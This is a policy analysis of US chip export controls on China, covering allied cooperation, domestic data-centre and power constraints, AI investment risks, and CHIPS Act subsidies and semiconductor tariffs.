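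The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating countries, including Russia. They share a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom. Washington therefore can't use Wassenaar against China, and has negotiated its chip controls with one government at a time.

### What the embargo achieved

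Lind and Mastanduno accept that CoCom probably helped the West keep its technological lead. They cite the economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisitions of Western technology and concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. They also cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

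The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That is hard to reconcile with Mountain's figure, unless the two estimates measured different things. Both came from officials with a stake in the controls, since Mountain ran them and the department wanted them tightened.

The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had acquired about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had. American and West German companies also helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory.

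Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it couldn't absorb the Western technology it obtained. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and trying new technology put those quotas at risk. Military and civilian industry exchanged little. By the time engineers copied a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology. Managers at one chemical works made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

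Others give CoCom much more credit. ChinaTalk judges that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", and Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, says that export controls played a critical role in the West's victory, though they were easier to enforce because the communist economies traded so little with the West. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) is probably right that there is little hard evidence either way. The Soviet Union had a poor economic system and faced an embargo at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects.

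The argument about absorption is also awkward for critics of today's controls. If the Soviets wasted much of the technology they acquired, denying them more would have made little difference. Chinese companies are far better at using foreign technology, as their success with solar panels and batteries shows, so each machine the allies withhold should matter more. Lind and Mastanduno are gloomier, concluding that China will both get around the controls and adapt to them. A Hoover Institution paper argues instead that China shares some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems, which may protect the American lead better than any export restriction.

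### Why restrictions grow and allies resist

Sullivan described the American controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Lind and Mastanduno's first of three findings about CoCom is that such controls spread to more technologies. Civilian technology always has some military use, and during the 1970s American officials shifted their attention from products to the know-how for making them, which is even harder to divide into civilian and military. One Pentagon report recommended controlling ordinary computers because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

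Presidents also used the controls to punish Soviet conduct unrelated to the listed goods, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. No official wanted to be responsible for a sale that later proved embarrassing. When trucks from a factory with Western equipment carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan in 1979, politicians were outraged, although CoCom had considered the equipment harmless.

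The same pressures are visible now. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he fought every day to keep the "yard" of controlled technologies small. Some of the growth since 2022 has closed real gaps, such as the one for high-bandwidth memory, but politics has also played a part. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, bills to restrict sales of chip technology to China had stalled in Congress for more than a year until the scandal over Jensen Huang and a suspected Chinese agent. Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive after 11 days, but by then Congress was moving towards new restrictions on ASML, which had no part in the affair.

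Their second finding is that controls leak, partly because governments grant exceptions. CoCom members could ask one another for permission to sell a restricted item. During the détente of the 1970s, they granted thousands of these exceptions a year, including one for American machines for making ball bearings that probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Washington's requests led other members to ask for more exceptions. Under the current controls, Washington has granted waivers to Korean and Taiwanese companies with factories in China.

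Controls also strain alliances. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to European companies using American technology. Margaret Thatcher, usually his closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to honour their Soviet contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

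Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation against China to be even harder than it was against the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was stationed in the middle of Germany, whereas China doesn't directly threaten the Netherlands. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' total, but China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Since the allies now announce their rules at different times, Chinese companies can stockpile in between. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) adds that the American share of the world economy has fallen from 40 per cent to under 26 per cent, and that Washington has put tariffs on the countries whose help it wants.

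Those are good reasons to expect friction, but the controls have survived a good deal of it so far. To reduce it, Lind and Mastanduno recommend restricting fewer technologies. They advise against a new CoCom because a formal organisation would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China, and some might decline to join.

### The Netherlands and Japan

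The Netherlands widened its controls from EUV machines to the most capable deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2023. It agreed only "under significant duress", according to a former Biden official whom Lind and Mastanduno interviewed. The Biden administration had told its allies that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying China. The Dutch extended their rules to more equipment in September 2024 and April 2025. These rules closely followed Washington's but left licensing decisions to the Dutch government, to which ASML now applies (Tom's Hardware, *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*).

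The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would take much of that decision away. It mainly targets immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water and which SMIC uses to make Huawei's AI chips. American officials would have 150 days to persuade allies to match American controls, with a possible 90-day extension, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If they failed, Washington would apply its rules directly to the foreign companies. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators softened one provision so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines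 in China, but would no longer be banned outright from doing so.

China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company's finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing could cut operating income by 16 or 17 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML could also be unable to obey both sides, because China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

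The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. In The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, he says he too wants to keep sensitive technology from harming Dutch security, but that this "must happen on a voluntary basis". In November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch aimed to stop the bill from passing.

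Japan can withhold more kinds of equipment than the Netherlands can. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material for EUV printing, Japanese chemical companies make most of the advanced coatings, and Nikon is the only company besides ASML that sells immersion DUV machines. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. It balked when Washington wanted to add chemicals. Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, so the MATCH Act threatens it at least as much. But Japan has stronger reasons than the Dutch to cooperate, because it has a territorial dispute with China and relies on American forces for its defence.

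### South Korea and Taiwan

SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea's suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), also make much of their ordinary memory at factories in China that need a steady supply of new tools and parts. SK Hynix's chairman said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

South Korea had not passed its own chip controls when Lind and Mastanduno wrote. Its companies follow the American rules, and Washington has rewarded them with waivers to bring restricted equipment, except the most advanced, into their Chinese factories. At the end of 2025, Washington replaced the open-ended waivers with one-year approvals. Yearly renewal lets the companies keep operating in China and gives Washington a regular opportunity to withdraw its consent.

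In Taiwan, TSMC received a similar waiver for its Chinese factory. The company has a lot at stake in China, but it depends far more on American customers and tools. Taiwan's government needs American help to deter an attack, and in 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. TSMC has still been a source of leaks. In 2024 it cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after investigators found a piece of silicon made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors. By outside estimates, Huawei obtained more than two million such pieces, so deceiving one supplier can yield more than years of small-scale smuggling.

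### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours matter because Chinese companies rent computing power there or have chips forwarded through them. They stand to lose both data-centre investment and trade with China. Washington has pressed them mainly with restrictions, such as the licence requirement of November 2026. In July 2025 Malaysia had already introduced its own permits for exporting or forwarding American AI chips, which suggests that the pressure can at least produce formal rules.

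The Gulf states offer money, cheap energy and land for data centres, and Washington has treated them more generously. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that had agreed to remove Huawei's equipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, subject to security conditions. A Gulf government that let China use the chips would risk losing all later deliveries, but this threat is a weaker deterrent if the first deliveries are very large.

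### When Washington cut off its allies

Allies also help with denial because they expect to share in the technology it protects. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

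The government gave Anthropic no detailed reason for the order. The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a flaw it considered minor. The order made no exception for allies. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos 5 to find security flaws in power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure. Those countries included Japan and South Korea, whose help Washington needs with tools and memory.

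The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in France a few days later. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed the need to "build out and diversify", according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). President Macron was glad that Washington recognised the dangers of advanced AI but called its reaction "strictly nationalist". Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he also promised more money for French AI companies in case cooperation fails. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes officials' discussions about giving "trusted partners" access to American models, but the summit ended without an agreement.

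None of these leaders threatened to sell China more. Macron even said that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments. The effect on chip controls will therefore probably come slowly, as Europe and Canada try to depend less on the United States. An ally that has its own models, or doubts that it will get American ones, has less to gain from protecting an American lead.

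### Whose defection would matter

| Supplier | Denied goods | Who else could supply them | What China would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Nobody | Leading-edge manufacturing, after years of practice |
| Netherlands | Immersion DUV machines and servicing | Nikon for new machines | More chips from existing methods |
| Japan | Coating, etching and other tools, chemicals | American and some Chinese companies for many tools | Replacements for much American equipment |
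| South Korea | HBM | Micron, and CXMT in time | Many more AI chips within months |
| Taiwan | Leading-edge fabrication | Samsung and Intel, less well | Much better processors within months |
| Southeast Asia and the Gulf | Rented or forwarded chips | One another | More compute at once, until deliveries stop |

South Korea's defection would probably help China fastest. It would relieve Huawei's shortage of HBM, and Huawei already has SMIC processors to pair with the memory. TSMC could make Huawei far better processors, but without more memory Huawei could not sell many of them. If Taiwan and South Korea both defected, China would have most of what it needs for competitive AI chips without owning an EUV machine. If the Netherlands stopped cooperating on EUV, China would take longer to benefit, but the effect would be harder to reverse because China could then make advanced processors itself.

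The allies that supply chips and chipmaking tools are unlikely to abandon the controls completely. SK Hynix and TSMC need American tools, and ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate in ways that would soon stop their production. Allied governments are more likely to enforce the controls weakly, by approving doubtful licences or investigating slowly. Even that could undermine the controls on products that have substitutes. If the Netherlands refused to sell immersion DUV machines while Japan allowed Nikon to, ASML would lose orders and China would still get some machines.

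Servicing is different because Nikon can't easily maintain ASML's machines. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore do little at first. But without ASML's engineers, the fabs' yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. Critics of the MATCH Act expect Chinese companies to respond by hiring ASML's local staff and taking the machines apart to learn how they work.

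## Investing in computing power at home

The American lead in compute is a ratio, so the United States can increase it by building data centres as well as by keeping chips from China. Suppose American companies have 70 units of compute and Chinese companies have 10, which is roughly their shares of the world's total. Doubling the American figure has the same effect as halving the Chinese one:

140 ÷ 10 = 14 and 70 ÷ 5 = 14.

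If compute grows fivefold a year, either change would put China about five months further behind.

If the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, the United States can double its 7-to-1 lead by adding 70 units or by reducing China's total by five. Each chip denied to China therefore changes the ratio far more than each chip added at home. But Washington can't confiscate the chips China already has or stop Huawei from making more, and denying China chips doesn't give American companies more compute. The United States also has to keep building to maintain its lead. If American compute stayed the same for a year while China's grew by a factor of 2.5, the ratio would fall from 7 to 2.8.

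### What companies are already building

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to company figures collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. These totals include warehouses and foreign data centres, so they overstate the investment in American AI. They are still much larger than China's $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure, which CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes. At their current rate, the four companies spend $295 billion in a little over four months.

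American companies can build data centres quickly. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. In Indiana, Amazon brought nearly 500 megawatts online for Anthropic within 18 months. The Indiana site alone appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

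### What proponents want from government

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre to find out what matters most to the companies that build them. In the United States, such a data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life, and several changes would reduce that value:

| Change | Lost value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
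| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20 per cent tariff on servers, with 60 per cent passed on to buyers | $172 million |

The exact figures depend on assumptions about future revenue, but it is plausible that time matters. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the initial cost and have similar prices everywhere, so a country can't gain much by offering cheap land or labour.

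Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore want governments to speed up approvals and grid connections rather than subsidise data centres. They would prioritise projects that bring their own clean power or agree to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. They would also charge developers to stay in the queue, because many requests are speculative. Industry insiders told them that two-thirds of data-centre power requests disappear when developers have to pay.

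The federal government has adopted some of this agenda. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to make federal land available for AI data centres and power plants, and days later President Trump cut back environmental reviews for energy projects. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration proposed exempting more data centres from detailed reviews, offering more federal land and building high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. But Egan (2025) points out in *Global Compute and National Security* that opponents can still delay individual projects in court unless Congress changes the law.

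Security is the area where companies are least likely to do enough on their own. If spies steal a model's parameters, its developer may lose some sales, but the United States loses much of the advantage that the compute was supposed to provide. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed special compute zones that would combine faster construction with better security. The government can also buy compute for its own agencies or for university researchers. These purchases are tiny compared with private spending, but the government can insist on protections that most customers wouldn't pay for.

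### Local opposition

Many Americans don't want data centres near them. The newsletter Faster, Please! cites a Heatmap poll in which 75 per cent of respondents opposed local development. Legislators in states including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new projects. After the November 2026 elections, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said it was watching pledges by newly elected Democratic governors to slow construction, according to bdnews24's *IMF monitoring AI developments, too early to say if AI reassessment underway* (2026).

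Developers have usually responded to opposition by going to a friendlier state. Texas has attracted them because its grid operator connects new power projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country. It lets power plants connect before every grid upgrade is finished and reduces their output when lines are full. The Texas pause on grid approvals is therefore more worrying than one Virginia county's refusal, because developers went to Texas to avoid such refusals. In the Carnegie model, the United States ranks second among ten countries as a place to build, but a one-year delay would put it fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Finland, Canada and India.

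### Can cheap electricity make up for weaker chips?

China generated about a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. According to Liang and Chen, Elon Musk has projected that China could generate nearly three times as much in 2026. China built its recent nuclear reactors in an average of six years and seven months, compared with ten years and five months in the United States, though the American average comes from two reactors at one plant.

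American power projects spend years waiting for permission to connect to the grid. The queue has grown to more than 2,100 gigawatts, which exceeds the entire grid's capacity, and 30 to 50 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 may slip to 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. Some data centres avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, but this costs more and is hard for the largest sites. GE Vernova, a leading turbine manufacturer, is sold out through 2028.

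In January 2026 Musk said that American companies might soon be producing "more chips than we can turn on", as Fortune reported. A rough calculation shows why. Nvidia's expected 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s. If its newer chips need half as much power as the H100 for the same processing, or about 0.75 kilowatts per H100-equivalent with cooling, that output needs around 17 gigawatts. If American data centres receive 72 per cent of that output, as in recent years, they will need more than 12 gigawatts to run it. By one estimate, the United States added only about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2000 and 2023, after adjusting for how steadily the plants run.

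China has the opposite problem. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Suppose its chips need three times as much electricity as an H100 for the same processing:

880,000 × 1.5 kilowatts × 3 ≈ 4 gigawatts.

Over a year that comes to about 35 terawatt-hours, or less than 0.4 per cent of the electricity China generated in 2023. China can easily run inefficient chips and connect more of them together. But extra electricity won't help SMIC make more processors or CXMT make more high-bandwidth memory. Cheap power would become a much larger advantage if China overcame its shortage of chips.

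Egan argues that American energy problems strengthen the case for export restrictions. A chip that an American company can't plug in until 2028 could run in China almost immediately.

Utilities also have to decide how much to build without knowing how much electricity AI will need. CSIS (2025) reports that RAND expected AI data centres to need 327 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, while McKinsey expected data centres of every kind to need between 171 and 219 gigawatts. If a utility builds for RAND's forecast and McKinsey is right, the utility's other customers may have to pay for power plants that aren't needed.

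### At home, with allies or in the Gulf

Egan, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the American policy up to 2025 "compute containment". She thinks it had the right goals but was incomplete, because it alienated countries that wanted chips and encouraged them to look for other suppliers. She would keep the largest training clusters in the United States and its closest allies, such as Britain and Australia, and sell less powerful computing to the rest of the world. This would protect the most advanced models while leaving less room for Chinese suppliers.

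The UAE shows how hard it would be to maintain that distinction. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and reportedly agreed to let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would receive a fifth of them, and American companies operating there would get the rest. G42 would also have to build an equivalent data centre in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. But Egan cites a forecast that training a leading model could require five gigawatts by 2030, so the Abu Dhabi campus could become a frontier training site. G42 also had to give up its Chinese investments, which reportedly went to another fund controlled by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed.

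Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a coalition of democracies to heavy reliance on the Gulf. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has renewable energy and a cool climate, and Australia has sunshine. The UAE comes first in their ranking because it takes only about 22 months to start operating a data centre there, but that ranking leaves out the war with Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The UAE falls to sixth in the paper's prolonged-war scenario. The Gulf states together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

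The allies are slow to build data centres, which take an estimated 34 months to start operating in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A coalition would spread the risk, but until its members build faster, Washington would be asking companies to accept delays, and companies value speed more than almost anything else a government can offer.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), gives higher priority to reaching foreign markets before China does. In an interview with Faster, Please! about the institute's report *Voltcraft*, he says the United States makes about 20 times as much compute as China and could still make eight times as much in 2028. By then, China could meet about a third of its own demand, and he expects it to offer a serious alternative abroad in 2028 or 2029. He wants American cloud companies to operate data centres in the Gulf, Southeast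 Asia and Japan before that happens, with part of their capacity serving American users. Some chips might have to go to data centres in places like Singapore before those in American cities like Des Moines.

The GAIN AI Act shows the same conflict over who should get chips first. Its sponsors originally wanted American buyers to get priority over foreign ones, but according to Fedasiuk, the bill changed to make it easier for American cloud companies to install chips overseas.

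The eightfold figure needs some care because, as Fedasiuk notes, the gap depends on whether one counts chips, the electricity they use or the processing they do. Epoch AI, which measures processing power, forecasts that Huawei will produce only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. If that is closer to the truth, China will have few chips to export by then. Beijing could still send some abroad to win influence, but that would leave fewer for its own AI companies.

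Fedasiuk fears a repeat of 5G, the mobile network technology that Huawei sold around the world before Washington organised a response. Early sales can create lasting habits, as they did with Nvidia's CUDA software. But data centre operators replace AI chips every three to six years, so those that install Nvidia chips in 2027 will choose again between 2030 and 2033, when Chinese alternatives may be available.

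### The American AI export programme

The Trump administration's main tool for selling AI abroad is the American AI Exports Program, created under an executive order of July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the Commerce Department chooses which to support. CSIS describes two possible sources of money. The Export-Import Bank offers American exporters loans, guarantees and insurance. The Development Finance Corporation invests in projects overseas, and says that partner governments now request AI data centres more than anything else. A related initiative, Pax Silica, brings allies and partners together to secure the supply chain.

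Huawei already sells packages like these. It can offer a government the data centre, cloud services, chips, cooling, training and maintenance, often through ministries it knows from earlier telecommunications projects, and as part of such a package a worse chip may be good enough. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that Americans view the competition too narrowly when they focus on chips, leading models and cloud computing. The Baker Institute (2025) recommends that the United States and its allies finance power plants along with data centres, since Chinese-linked companies can already influence power grids and 147 power plants in Southeast Asia.

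CSIS argues that Washington has many useful programmes but no grand strategy to connect them, and wants the White House to coordinate diplomacy, finance and export licences. Better coordination would help, but it wouldn't settle which customers should get chips while supply is short. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), Jamison, also at AEI, argues that restricting legitimate foreign customers sends them to competitors. He accepts that Washington should deny strategic rivals its most advanced capabilities, so he mainly objects to controls on everyone else.

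### What containment adds to private investment

Companies would probably build most of the new American computing capacity even without a policy of containment, because they expect to make money from it. Supporters of containment sometimes give the policy too much credit for this investment. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*, for example, justifies data centres by declaring "AI dominance" essential. Developers can use the same argument for almost any power plant or permit they already wanted.

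Containment can still help where companies' interests differ from the country's. A company may choose the UAE because it can open sooner there, and give little weight to the risk that Iran will bomb the site or the host government will move closer to Beijing. It may also spend too little on security, or avoid poorer countries where Washington wants an American presence. Government help with permits and power speeds up construction, though much of the benefit goes to companies that could afford to build anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are right to be sceptical of subsidies for such a well-funded industry.

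### If the boom is a bubble

A strategy that relies on private investment is vulnerable if investors change their minds. The combined free cash flow of the four big companies, meaning the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, but its parent company's shares still fell almost 13 per cent in a day when overall results disappointed investors. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

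Other companies depend more on debt and on circular financing, in which a large technology company invests in an AI company that then buys the investor's chips or cloud services. The IMF counted 14 such deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, according to Al Bayan's *صندوق النقد*. If one company earns less than it expected, its investors and suppliers can lose money at the same time. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) argues that the damage will be greater the longer the boom and this kind of financing continue.

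The IMF has estimated that an AI slump could leave the world economy 1.1 per cent smaller in 2028 than it otherwise expects, Post Today's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026) reports. On 19 November the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said she did not yet see a major market correction but expected "perhaps a little bit more", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026).

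A crash would reduce the American lead if China kept building. Suppose American compute grew by only 1.5 times a year while China's doubled. From a starting point of 7, the ratio after two years would be

7 × (1.5 ÷ 2)² ≈ 3.9.

China might well keep building, because a shortage of chips limits it more than a shortage of money, and the state provides some of the funding. The United States would still have its buildings and grid connections, but the chips inside would soon be out of date. Failed data-centre companies would have chips to sell, perhaps to smugglers, and Nvidia would have a stronger reason to press for more sales to China.

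The consequences also depend on why the boom ended. If AI had stopped improving, a smaller lead would matter less. If AI was still advancing but companies could no longer borrow, the United States could lose some of its lead just when computing power mattered most. Washington would then have to decide whether to buy computing power itself, which would cost far more than it has spent on AI so far.

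## Building chip factories in the United States

The US government can speed up permits for American data centres, but the processors inside them will probably come from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade or a war could stop deliveries immediately, and the American lead in compute would shrink. To reduce that risk, the government has used grants, tax credits, tariffs and a shareholding to get companies to build fabs in the United States.

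### How much of the supply is American

The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department finding that the United States "fully manufactures" only about 10 per cent of the chips it requires.

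Both figures include cheap chips for cars and washing machines. For logic chips below 10 nanometres, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, estimated that Taiwan had 69 per cent of capacity in 2022, South Korea 31 per cent and the United States almost none. TSMC and Intel have since started making such chips in Arizona.

The United States is further behind in the memory and packaging that AI chips also need. SK Hynix of South Korea earned more than half of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, and Samsung and Micron earned most of the rest. Micron is an American company, but it makes its most advanced memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC's packaging technique for joining memory to processors was available only in Taiwan when TechPowerUp reported on plans to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona,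 so the chips would have had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.

### Grants, loans and a tax credit

In the CHIPS Act of August 2022, Congress provided $39 billion to help companies build or expand fabs. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had promised 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects. About 59 per cent of the direct funding was for leading-edge logic chips and 20 per cent for leading-edge memory. The department pays companies as they reach agreed milestones. Another 12 companies signed preliminary agreements but had received no final award by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

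The tax credit may be worth more than the grants. It originally covered 25 per cent of what a company spent on a fab and its equipment, and Congress raised it to 35 per cent in 2025. On a $20 billion fab that could be $7 billion, whereas TSMC's grant for three fabs was $6.6 billion, according to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the grant programme. The credit applies only to fabs whose construction begins before 31 December 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, less than a month before the deadline, though the timing may be a coincidence.

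Chip companies' behaviour suggests that the subsidies mattered, although President Trump has argued that companies don't spend the grants on fabs and that tariffs work better. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the subsidies. TSMC and Samsung later postponed fabs while they waited for their awards, and TSMC gave uncertainty about the funding as one reason.

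The Trump administration kept the programme but tried to get more investment for each dollar of subsidy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a contribution of 4 per cent or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron met that standard by announcing bigger projects. TSMC's $6.6 billion subsidy was about 10 per cent of its original $65 billion plan, and is 2.5 per cent of the $265 billion it now plans to invest. Samsung's $4.7 billion subsidy is still almost 13 per cent of its $37 billion plan. The later bargain may turn out to be worse than these percentages suggest, because a company can announce a larger total long before it has to spend the money.

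### The government's stake in Intel

Intel is the only American company that tries to make leading-edge logic chips, and it has had trouble finding outside customers. In August 2025 the government converted Intel's federal funding into a 9.9 per cent stake, which would make the government Intel's largest shareholder. The government agreed to release $5.7 billion from Intel's CHIPS award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the military with advanced chips.

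The government had already promised Intel most of this money, so taxpayers got shares for what would otherwise have been a grant. In return, the government released Intel from the construction milestones in its original award. The new deal therefore does less to get fabs built than the old one did. Intel had already postponed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, and in July 2025 it repeated that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers.

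The agreement does discourage Intel from abandoning manufacturing altogether. If Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51 per cent, the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. If the shares were trading at $40 by then, the government would get them at half price, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's finance chief has said that this option should deter a sale.

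The stake in Intel also gives the government a financial interest in one chipmaker while it sets tariffs and export rules for all of them. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service warn of favouritism, while others expect Intel to become a "national champion". A month after the deal, Nvidia agreed to develop products with Intel. That agreement may help Intel more than the federal money did, because a fab without customers loses money even if it was cheap to build.

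### Tariffs with a large exemption

On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The tariff covers very few products. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* gives two sets of thresholds, which use the same total processing performance (TPP) as the export rules:

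- TPP of 14,000 to 17,500, with memory that moves 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second
- TPP of 20,800 to 21,100, with memory that moves 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second

Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it falls in the first range. The H100 and the newer B200 fall outside both ranges, because the H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, and the B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high. Supply Chain Dive names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the main targets.

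Even those chips are exempt if the importer uses them for certain purposes in the United States, including research, repairs, and data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of power demand for AI. The most obvious remaining buyers are in China. Washington allows H200 sales there only if the chips first pass through the United States for testing, and Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) notes limits on the refunds that importers normally get when they re-export goods. In practice, the tariff looks more like a charge on sales to China than an incentive to build fabs in the United States.

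A broader tariff would be a much stronger but much more expensive incentive. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that companies imported $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid almost no duty on them. At 25 per cent, they would have owed about $36 billion. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that charging data centres the full rate would cost the economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents technology companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimate is probably towards the high end. But the tariff would still harm the economy and set back data centre construction, because American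 fabs could not replace most of these imports for years. It would make data centres more expensive immediately and might bring more fabs around 2030.

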